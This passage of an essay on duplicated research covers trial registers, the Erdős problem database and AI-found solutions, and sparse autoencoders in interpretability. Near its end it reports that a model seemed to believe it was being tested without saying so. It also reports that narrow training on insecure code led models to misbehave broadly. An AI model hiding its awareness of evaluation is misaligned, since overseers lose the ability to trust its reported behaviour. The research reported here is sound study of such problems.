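A team that finds a similar plan still has to decide whether to stop. Many registered reviews take years or never appear, and few entries have an up-to-date status. If the first team has given up and the second stops too, nobody does the review. The second team could ask the first whether it is still working on the review, but it may not get a reply. PROSPERO could make the decision easier by marking a plan as inactive unless its authors confirmed every few months that they were still working on it.

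### Trial registers and hydroxychloroquine

Clinical trial registers have better coverage because, since 2005, the leading medical editors have required researchers to register a trial in advance if they want to publish it. The editors mainly wanted to stop researchers from hiding unwelcome results or changing a trial's main outcome after seeing the data. A register can do this even if nobody reads an entry until the trial is over, but it can prevent a repeated trial only if someone reads the entry before planning another one.

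Many researchers who should search trial registers don't. In *Impact of searching clinical trial registries in systematic reviews of pharmaceutical treatments*, Baudard, Yavchitz and colleagues examined 223 reviews published in 2014 and early 2015, and found that 52% did not report searching any register. Among Cochrane reviews, 84% reported a search, compared with 29% of the others.

Baudard and colleagues then searched trial registers for 95 of the reviews that had not done so. They found 122 eligible trials, with 52,743 patients, that the reviews had missed. Results were available for 63 of these, so for the other 59 the register entry may have been the only easily found sign that the trial had taken place. The search took fairly little work, with a median of 23 records to screen per review. When the researchers added the missing results to 14 of the reviews, some estimates changed by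 more than 20%, but none of the overall conclusions changed.

Reviewers try to find every trial of a treatment, so they have more reason than most researchers to search registers. People planning a new trial may search even less, though nobody seems to have measured this. Puljak and Lund say it is hard to estimate whether registration has reduced repeated trials. None of the 775 redundant heart-attack trials in mainland China appeared in a register, so registration can't have stopped them.

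During the COVID-19 pandemic, register entries were public and researchers knew that others were working on the same question. Even so, in the first half of 2020 they registered more than a hundred trials of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment or preventive for COVID-19. Many were small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 25% to 20%, a trial needs about 1,100 patients in each of its two groups. That is the combined enrollment of 22 trials with 100 patients each.

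The British RECOVERY trial was large enough to give an answer on its own. More than 170 hospitals followed one simple plan, and 4,716 of their patients took part in the hydroxychloroquine comparison. In June 2020 the investigators announced that the drug did not reduce deaths. In the full results, published later that year, 27.0% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of those who had usual care.

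Some parallel work made sense in an emergency, because patients could have died while researchers waited for one trial to finish before starting another. But Scherer's argument for several attempts is weakest when they all share one method, and these trials all tested the same drug. Spreading the patients across several drugs would have given doctors a better chance of finding one that worked. A register could show each hospital how many others were testing hydroxychloroquine, but it gave nobody the authority to combine the trials or move patients to a different one. Hospitals in RECOVERY could do both through a shared plan that tested several treatments at once.

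### Does registering an idea invite rivals?

Researchers may refuse to register a project because a faster team could read the entry and finish first. When GAO's auditors contacted 27 companies and industry associations in the 1970s, only one company and two associations were willing to give the Smithsonian exchange details of their projects. The others worried about losing trade secrets and their lead over competitors. Industry paid for 40% of American research and development but supplied only 400 to 600 of the exchange's projects.

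The risk of being scooped depends on how long it takes to copy the work. A rival who reads about a drug trial still needs funding, ethical approval and patients, so the first team's lead is fairly safe. That may be one reason medical researchers accepted compulsory registration. A theorist with a promising idea has much less protection, because a rival might need only a few weeks. Psychology falls between the two, and the 2023 survey of psychologists suggests that the fear of being scooped exceeds the danger there. However, the survey may make registration look safer than it is, because people with the most valuable ideas may be the ones who don't register.

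A register can record an entry's date but keep its contents private for a while. The Open Science Framework, a website where researchers can preregister studies, lets them hide an entry for up to four years. Under American law, the entries for some trials of new medical devices also stay private until regulators have cleared the device. The Protein Data Bank does something similar with finished structures.

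A hidden entry can prove who had an idea first, which protects the researcher against a later accusation of copying, but it doesn't warn anyone else. The Leiden and Irvine teams both had dated deposits in the Protein Data Bank, but neither deposit stopped the other team from finishing the same structure. A longer embargo makes researchers more willing to register but leaves rivals uninformed for longer, and there is no good evidence on what length is best.

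Registers can also accept partial disclosure. In a Smithsonian exchange trial on isotope research, companies described their work in general terms, without details of individual projects. Such descriptions can show a funder that a subject is crowded, but they are too vague for a scientist to find out whether someone else is doing the same experiment.

A register's staff could solve that problem by comparing the hidden entries. If two matched closely, they could ask each team privately whether it wanted to be put in touch with the other, and reveal nothing more unless both agreed. But asking would tell each team that it had a rival, which might make both of them rush. This would work best early in a project, when the teams still gain more from dividing the work than from racing to finish it.

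## The Erdős problems: a shared list that was out of date

A problem list records which questions are still open, so it works only if whoever keeps it notices when one is answered. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of questions scattered through papers and letters, and offered cash prizes for some of them. Answers to his questions have often gone unnoticed.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the Erdős problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he put the list online for his own convenience and thought perhaps nobody else would use it. The list began with a couple of hundred problems and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025, when he added a comment section.

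### What "open" means

Each problem has its own page with a label such as "open", "proved" or "disproved". Partial results appear in the text of the page, and some labels cover cases in between, such as "decidable", which means that only a finite computation remains. Bloom wrote in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a forum for users of the proof-checking program Lean, that when such a problem counts as solved is partly a matter of taste.

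"Open" is the least reliable label, because one paper can show that a problem has been solved but no search can show that it hasn't. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the label as meaning, in practice, roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked for a solution on the internet and failed to find it. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, and some of the solutions were years old.

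### Ten finds announced as solutions

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, had identified answers to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". In fact, GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them.

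Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025), he explained that "open" meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had shared it apologised.

The finds were still useful, as Bloom himself said. At the earlier rate of 111 changes in 20 months, the ten corrections would have taken nearly two months. Each one could also save a mathematician from proving a known result again.

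### A search of 700 open problems

Google DeepMind ran a larger search from 2 to 9 December 2025. Feng and colleagues gave an AI agent called Aletheia, built on the company's Gemini model, all 700 problems that Bloom's database then marked as open. The agent wrote an answer to each problem, then checked its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, rejecting 488 and leaving 212.

A team of mathematicians then went through the 212 answers. Most of the team were not experts in the relevant subjects, so they worked quickly and accepted that some of their judgements would be unreliable. They narrowed the answers to 27, which specialists examined closely. If an answer was correct but might not be new, the specialists consulted outside experts. The table shows the final verdicts on all 212.

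| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Correct, but someone had already found the answer | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Most of the 50 answers in the second row came from faulty or ambiguous wording. In some cases Erdős had misstated the question or the website had miscopied it, which made it far too easy. In others the agent used the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site.

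Two of the four new answers settled only one part of a problem. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four was worth a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

An earlier version of the study counted five new answers and eight existing ones. After it appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that the agent's answer to part of problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted under problem 367. Feng and colleagues reclassified that answer as existing in February 2026. They had already made several such changes, and at one point had counted nine answers as new. Every reduction came from discovering earlier work, not mathematical errors.

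### How many open problems already had answers?

The nine problems with existing answers are 1.3% of the 700, but two of those answers were incomplete. Van Doorn's comment dealt with one of the three questions in problem 935, and the earlier work on problem 659 left out a case. Excluding those two, at least seven problems, or 1%, had already been solved.

The true share is probably higher, because the search could have missed solved problems. The agent might have failed to find or reconstruct an answer, its own check might have rejected a good one, or the mathematicians might have discarded one during their quick first pass. When the agent answered the wrong question, its answer didn't show whether anyone had solved the right one. Earlier solutions may also turn up for the four problems with "new" answers. If the search found a quarter of the solved problems, there were 36, or 5% of the list,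 and if it found a tenth, there were 90, or 13%.

Nine of the agent's 13 correct answers (69%) were to problems that had already been solved, but the same share can't be assumed for all the open problems. The agent was much more likely to succeed on a problem with a published solution, because it could look the solution up and because problems that others have solved tend to be easier. If 50 of the 700 problems already had solutions, for example, the agent would have answered 18% of those (9 of 50) and only 0.6% of the rest (4 of 650). Solved problems would then make up 69% of its correct answers but only 7% of the list.

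### Where the answers had been

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because their solutions were obscure, not because the problems were difficult. The nine earlier solutions came from very different sources.

| Problem | Where the earlier answer was | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | A paper by Erdős himself and D. J. Newman, older than the question | 1977 |
| 1089 | A remark in a paper on a related subject | 1981 |
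| 992 | A journal article on trigonometric series | 1994 |
| 591 | Two independent results, one of them never published | by 1999 |
| 705 | A thesis, followed by a two-part article | 1999–2000 |
| 1105 | An article on one half of the problem and an unpublished paper on the other | 2005 and 2021 |
| 397 | A test used to select China's mathematical olympiad team | 2012 |
| 659 | A blog post that left out one case | 2014 |
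| 935 | Van Doorn's comment on another page of the same database | 2025 |

Some of these would have been very hard to find. The 1981 remark doesn't mention Erdős, and its authors apparently didn't know they had answered one of his questions. Problem 992 asks about "discrepancy", a measure of how evenly a sequence is spread out, but the title of the article that solves it refers to "uniform distribution". Mathematicians lost track of the eigenvector formula for similar reasons.

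Others were easy to find. Problem 1105 asks about "anti-Ramsey numbers" of cycles and paths, and "An anti-Ramsey theorem on cycles" settles the first half. A keyword search should have found it. But at one day per problem, a thorough search for 700 open problems would take a mathematician about three years. An AI agent can do the first pass in a week, which may be its most useful contribution to a list like this.

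### Finding a proof or remembering it

An AI model may reproduce a proof it read during training without saying where it came from. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They sorted the nine existing answers into five the agent had found in the literature and four it seemed to have worked out itself. They checked those four by reading the agent's reasoning logs for signs that it had consulted the earlier solution.

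The logs record what the agent looked up, but not what the model had absorbed in training. In the most suspicious case, Problem 1089, the agent never opened the 1981 paper but repeatedly mentioned its sequel, and Feng and colleagues think the model was very likely reproducing the earlier work. Problem 935 is the best evidence of real rediscovery, because van Doorn posted his comment after the model's training cutoff and the logs show that the agent did not visit the page.

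Wasted effort depends less on whether the model remembered a proof than on whether someone notices that the proof is old. Feng and colleagues spent more time searching for earlier solutions than on any other step. Lean can't do this search because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

They say that human mathematicians very rarely publish results that turn out to be already known, and suggest that AI does so more often because its solutions are too simple for a person to have bothered publishing. They also think it plausible that people had already found all the AI solutions to Erdős problems that still appear to be new. If so, some of this repetition wastes little effort, because an expert could have solved the problem quickly. But experts could still lose a lot of time if they have to check every answer.

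### The list in late 2026

The database has grown since the Google study, and so has the share of problems with a recorded solution. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* gives the latest figures, based on changes in the database's files.

| Date | Problems | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest snapshot | about 990 | 352 | 35.5% |
| Early 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 41% |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 46% |
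| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 47% |

The number of resolved problems rose by 224 between the first snapshot and the last, but Bloom and his contributors added about 230 problems over the same period, so the number without a recorded solution hardly changed. It was 645 in October. Some problems count as resolved because someone found a solution in an old paper, so the increase doesn't measure how much new mathematics people or AI systems produced.

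The list can still fall behind. In October, five problems that had a solution in Lean still counted as unresolved. Delays like these should be short, because the solution is already on record and only needs someone to review it, whereas an overlooked remark in a 1981 paper could go unnoticed for another 45 years.

### What a shared list prevents and what it attracts

A shared list lets people record a solution where the next person will look. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first solution by AI alone to an open Erdős problem. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled problem 333 in 1977. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, and said it was the second time he had made this mistake.

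The correction came from the Google team, whose agent had found the 1977 paper more than two weeks earlier. The team was holding back its results until it had checked them all. Before it published in January 2026, other people had independently reached five of its 13 answers, including this one. Waiting made sense for the answers that might be new, since many of them turned out to be old. But the team could have posted references to existing papers immediately, because anyone could check them, and Barreto and Price would then have known to try another problem.

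The comment section also helps people work together before they finish. In November 2025 van Doorn posted some progress on problem 1102, and Terence Tao replied the same day with what he thought was a flaw. Van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was right, and the two then collaborated. Pages also have a field where users can say they are working on the problem, so the database is also a small register of ongoing research. Nobody had filled in the field on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #143* by December 2025. One page isn't enough to tell how often people use the field, but anyone trying to solve a problem first has a reason to leave it blank.

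The list has also drawn many solvers to the same problems. By 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, several start-ups and many hobbyists were testing AI systems on them. In May a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the problems still open in August and gave five AI models up to $300 per problem. The best model solved two, and the other four solved none.

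Adamczewski and Bloom repeated the attempts on purpose, to compare the models, and they reported every failure. Most people announce only their successes, so later solvers can't tell which methods others have tried on a problem and may repeat failed attempts. A record of failures would help, both for the Erdős problems and for the problem lists that alignment researchers keep. It would need to name the model and the budget, because a problem that one model can't solve may be easy for another.

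The computing cost of this repetition is modest, about $1.9 million if ten groups each spent $300 per problem on all 645 unresolved problems. The effects on people may matter more. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that the site now attracts AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore." His decision avoids duplication but removes a solver who might have used a different method.

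### Two proofs on the same day

AI companies have also converged on problems that everyone in the field knows are open, so no list is needed. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying together exactly one number from each row and each column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, gives the example of a 3×3 grid containing 1 to 9 in order, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

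A 20×20 grid has more than two billion billion such products. The subtractions in the determinant allow shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size, n. Valiant conjectured that no fixed power is enough for the permanent.

Both companies proved this, but their results differ in strength. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of operations in each proof. With c and d as positive constants, they can be written as

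n^(c (log n)^(1/3)) for Anthropic and n^(d (log n)^(1/4)) for OpenAI

In both formulas the exponent keeps growing as n grows, so the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The exponent grows faster in Anthropic's formula, which means that for large grids its result implies OpenAI's. (Both are far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method needs.)

The second proof therefore added nothing to what mathematicians knew about the size of the minimum. It also added little certainty, because Anthropic had already released a version of its proof that Lean had checked.

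The repeated work may have added something to the methods. 张 reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ in several key steps. Aaronson's first impression was that the techniques look similar, because both compress the calculation and then use diagonalisation, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. One of the steps that differ might still help with a harder problem, such as whether P equals NP, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

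The four-hour gap was probably too short for OpenAI to have started after seeing Anthropic's paper, so the conjecture would still have been resolved that day if Anthropic had never tried. Merton would have called this a multiple. By Scherer's reasoning, neither effort was necessarily a mistake, though the case for a second attempt is weaker if both companies' models tend to try the same approach.

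More such ties are likely. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in a few months, and Aaronson is certain that the companies have P versus NP in mind. Better records of what is open would not stop the companies from working on the same problem. They would have to agree to divide up the problems, or at least to try different methods, and a company that wants to be first has little reason to do either.

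## Sparse autoencoders: a repeated idea in alignment research

Repeated work is harder to identify in alignment research than in mathematics, where researchers can usually tell when two people have proved the same theorem. Alignment researchers more often develop methods, and it is not always clear whether using an old method on a new kind of system repeats earlier work. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study the inner workings of AI models, are an example. Neuroscientists published the underlying idea in 1996. In 2023, two teams published papers within three weeks of each other that applied it to language models.

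### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Many of these numbers come from single units called neurons, which often have no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at once.

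A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those concepts. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set, where each feature is a fixed pattern of activations. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder multiplies each feature by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

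‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction and cᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. α sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.1, it could describe the activations in several ways.

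| Description | Reconstruction error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × A + 4 × B | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 5 × C | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 × B | 9 | 4 | 9.4 |
| No features | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Using C alone gives the lowest loss in the table. Reducing C's strength to 4.95 would lower the loss slightly further, because the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise. If α were 10 or more, the loss would be lowest with every feature off.

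The sparse autoencoder with the lowest loss doesn't necessarily describe the network correctly. The network might use "red" and "triangle" as separate concepts, but the sparsity penalty would still favour a single feature for "red triangle".

### From image patches to language models

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced this kind of sparse coding in *Nature* in 1996. They looked for features that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs with only a few active at a time. To find them, they minimised a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, and one of the penalties they tried was the sum of absolute values in the formula above. The resulting features resembled short edges at different angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

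Machine-learning researchers later trained autoencoders to do the same job. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, cites autoencoders from 2011 and 2014 that found edges in images. Other researchers applied sparse coding to word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. Bricken and colleagues cite several of these studies, including one by Subramanian and colleagues that used a sparse autoencoder.

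*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, March 2021) moved from fixed word embeddings to BERT, a language model whose activations for a word depend on the surrounding text. Olshausen was a co-author. The paper minimised the same two terms, but calculated the strengths by repeated approximation instead of training an encoder. One feature picked out "left" when it was a verb. A simple classifier that used only this feature scored 96.5% on a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, about the same as a version of BERT trained for the task (96.3%). The paper cited the work on word embeddings, but none of Olshausen's papers from the 1990s.

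Alignment researchers took up the idea after Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* in September 2022. The paper showed that small artificial networks can store more features than they have neurons, and suggested recovering those features with dictionary learning, the general name for learning such sets of features. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to do this.

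*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) built on that report and cited Yun's paper and a 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field. It added evidence that the features were easier to interpret than neurons or the results of several older methods. The team asked GPT-4 to describe each feature from examples, then had another model use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one set scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so many were far from clear, but the average score was higher than that of the alternatives in most layers.

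That paper appeared in mid-September, and Bricken's team at Anthropic published theirs on 4 October. They wrote that the decomposition "is not new" and credited Yun, Sharkey and Cunningham. They had trained on far more data and examined individual features in much more detail. They also compared two separately trained language models. The median correlation between a feature in one model and its closest match in the other was 0.72, while for neurons it was 0.46.

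### How similar were the two papers?

*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of Cunningham's team, lists the two papers' similarities and differences. Both teams used the same kind of loss and more features than the activations had dimensions. They differed mainly in what they studied and how long they trained.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
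|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 6 or 24 | 1 |
| Model parameters, excluding word tables | 19 million or 300 million | about 200,000 |
| Activations studied | Mainly the running total passed between layers | Neurons within the layer |
| Training data for the autoencoder | about 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Features that stopped responding | Left alone | Reset during training |

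Of the four kinds of duplication, this is closest to simultaneous discovery. Both teams knew and cited the earlier work, so it wasn't a late rediscovery. Neither paper was redundant, because one interim report had not established whether the method worked on language models. The post calls the result "a form of replication", but neither team had set out to check the other's work.

The discoveries were not fully independent, though. The post says that both teams followed Sharkey's report, although its author was unsure how directly the report had inspired Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues say they were already exploring sparse autoencoders as one of several approaches, and they credit Sharkey's team for concentrating on them. Merton would have expected several investigators to reach the same result soon after the necessary ideas became available.

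The earlier steps are harder to classify as duplication, because moving a method from photographs to language models can produce new knowledge even if the mathematics stays the same. Yun's paper overlaps more with the 2023 work, but researchers disagree about how much. Bricken and colleagues describe its set of features as "undercomplete", meaning it had fewer features than dimensions, while Yun and colleagues wrote that they typically used more features than dimensions.

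### Casper's criticism

In February 2023, before either paper appeared, Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a series of posts criticising interpretability research in AI safety. Casper argued that its researchers had isolated themselves from the rest of machine learning and had renamed or reinvented existing ideas.

One example was superposition, which Casper said was much the same problem as "entanglement". Other researchers had studied entanglement for years while trying to make each part of a network represent one thing. Another example was the aim of translating a network into a readable program. Computer scientists already worked on generating programs and translating between programming languages, and Casper thought that safety researchers had spent time on toy problems, with methods unlikely to scale, because they ignored this work.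 In the discussion, Casper said they knew of no good argument for isolation, renaming or reinvention, and asked a commenter to offer one.

Bricken and colleagues give a partial answer. They say that disentanglement research usually looks for as many factors as a network has dimensions, while superposition implies that there are more factors than dimensions. Forcing each neuron to represent one thing would therefore make the network discard useful features.

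"Towards Monosemanticity" explains why its researchers gave up on training language models whose neurons each respond to only one feature. In a simple example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even when only one neuron is active at a time and superposition is impossible.

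This shows that the two problems differ, but it doesn't answer the complaint about isolation. Language processing researchers had studied the internals of language models for years, and much of their work would fit common definitions of "mechanistic interpretability", although few people call it that. Different names also make earlier work harder to find. Yun's team called its features "transformer factors", while Cunningham's used "dictionary features".

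The history of sparse autoencoders only partly supports Casper. Both 2023 papers cited the work the method came from, so alignment researchers did not reinvent it out of ignorance. But later results suggest that they were slower to apply the lessons of that work than to cite it.

### Did the repetition waste time?

The longest delay that better reading might have shortened was the 21 months between Yun's paper and Sharkey's report. Yun and colleagues presented their method as a way to visualise language models, and alignment researchers had less reason to try it before the work on superposition. Sharkey's team posted its first results only three months after that work appeared, so the time lost was probably much less than 21 months.

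The overlap between the 2023 papers wasted little work. Cunningham's team could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one graphics processor. Anthropic's experiments were much larger, but most of the extra work went into questions that Cunningham's paper had not addressed. If Anthropic had stopped when that paper came out, it would have saved less than three weeks and lost the more detailed study.

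The repeated work was useful as a check on the basic finding, because features that appear in different models, in different parts of the network and with different training code are unlikely to result from a programming error or a quirk of one model.

The check could not test the assumptions the two teams shared. Both assumed that a sparse description would reveal the concepts the network uses, and both relied partly on the same automated way of scoring features. Scherer's argument about funding several teams applies here, because a second attempt adds less when it uses the same method. The field would have learned more from a team that compared the features with simpler methods on a practical task.

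### The disappointments of 2025

Researchers made that comparison two years later. In January 2025 a Stanford-led team released AxBench, a test of methods for detecting concepts inside a model and for steering its behaviour. Simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks. In March Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

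DeepMind's team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure practical progress.

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect concepts that someone has already thought of. *Position* argues that sparse autoencoders are best suited to discovering unknown concepts. Yun and colleagues made nearly the same point in 2021, writing that probes "can not reveal the structures beyond our prior knowledge". Alignment researchers could have used that earlier observation to choose better tests from the start.

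Earlier work had also anticipated some of the technical problems:

| Problem | Earlier warning or remedy | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty makes features look weaker than they are | In 2014 Makhzani and Frey kept a fixed number of the strongest features and dropped the penalty | OpenAI researchers adopted this approach for language models in 2024 |
| There may be no single correct set of features | Cunningham's appendix suggested this in 2023 | Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders do not find basic units |
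| A method can look good without revealing much about the network | In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested another interpretability method on networks with random weights | Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders with random baselines in 2026 |

In the example above, Makhzani and Frey's remedy would give feature C its full strength of 5 instead of 4.95. But *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) argues that limiting how many features can be active, as this remedy does, may stop some from responding when they should.

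Cunningham and colleagues reported a warning sign that was easy to miss. When they varied α, the weight on the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity changed smoothly, and no value clearly gave the right number of active features. Leask and colleagues later trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

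In disentanglement, the field Casper had pointed to, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can reliably separate the underlying factors in data without assumptions about the data or the model. Sparsity is such an assumption, so the proof doesn't rule out sparse autoencoders. But they also found that results depended heavily on the random numbers used to start training, which was a good reason to check whether sparse autoencoders found the same features each time they were trained.

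Bricken's team compared features between two models and found many close matches but also some poor ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can behave alike without learning the same features. A common way to score an autoencoder is by how well it preserves the model's performance. In one set of the paper's experiments, ten times as much training data raised this score only from 97.2% to 97.7%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that another team would find the same features.

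Researchers could see some problems without knowing the earlier literature. When Cunningham's team replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely next words.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but less often as the main part of a plan to understand whole models. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant. In December, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted over the past year from breaking networks into components towards research that could help with safety within 18 months. DeepMind's priorities had moved in the same direction a year earlier.

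Some newer methods keep the autoencoder's basic design. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

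*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description can contain enough information to identify the activations, and so allow a successful reconstruction, without correctly explaining what they do. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, as the "red triangle" example shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly address it by checking their findings with other methods.

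Another near-simultaneous discovery was also more informative because the teams used different methods. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in many other situations. In June 2025, two teams published evidence within a week of each other that a few patterns in the model's activations largely controlled this effect. Anna Soligo and colleagues found one such pattern by comparing average activations during good and bad behaviour, while an OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder. Their agreement is stronger evidence than two autoencoder studies would have been.

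### The example that nobody repeated

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, disputes the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image-recognition circuit that seemed to spread the concept of a car across unrelated dog neurons. It was the only such circuit they showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. Cammarata now thinks the network was combining related concepts in an ordinary way.

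In early checks of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main meaning, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that only about 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how one treats weak responses and what counts as a single meaning, so they don't yet settle the dispute. They also don't refute the experiments in which small artificial networks stored more features than they had neurons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

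If Cammarata is right, alignment researchers should have done more replication earlier. A few attempts to find the 2019 pattern in other networks could have tested whether it was common before many teams built tools to deal with it. These replications would have taken little work compared with the years spent on autoencoders, and they would have been useful whatever the result.

Cammarata's essay also contains a small rediscovery. Its main idea is that a neuron's meanings develop from one another, so a neuron for "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata notes that it first appeared in a "forgotten subsection" of a 2021 paper Cammarata co-wrote.

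## Reviews, problem lists and AI agents in alignment research

Alignment researchers who want to avoid repeating earlier work have to keep up with a fast-growing literature. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by topic. The number about AI safety, a category that includes alignment, rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), more than doubling each year on average. Of all the safety papers from those six years, 59% appeared in 2025.

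The number of specialists has grown much more slowly. By one rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that number was growing by about 20% a year. Many of the new papers therefore probably come from researchers who mainly work on something else. Fellowship programmes also expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Newcomers and occasional contributors are probably the least likely to know what others have tried.

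### Where the work appears

Conference papers are only part of the literature. To compile Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a team searched arXiv, two online forums, blogs and a year of Twitter posts, collected more than 3,000 links and kept about 800. OpenAI now puts much of its public safety research in system cards, the roughly 60-page reports it releases with new models. A finding in a system card has no title or abstract of its own, so a literature search can miss it, much as mathematicians missed the eigenvector formula.

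Researchers also use different words for related problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that only 9.5% contained keywords from both fields. Researchers in both fields study how to make models easier to understand and how to keep people in control of them. A safety researcher who searches only for familiar terms could miss an ethics paper on the same question.

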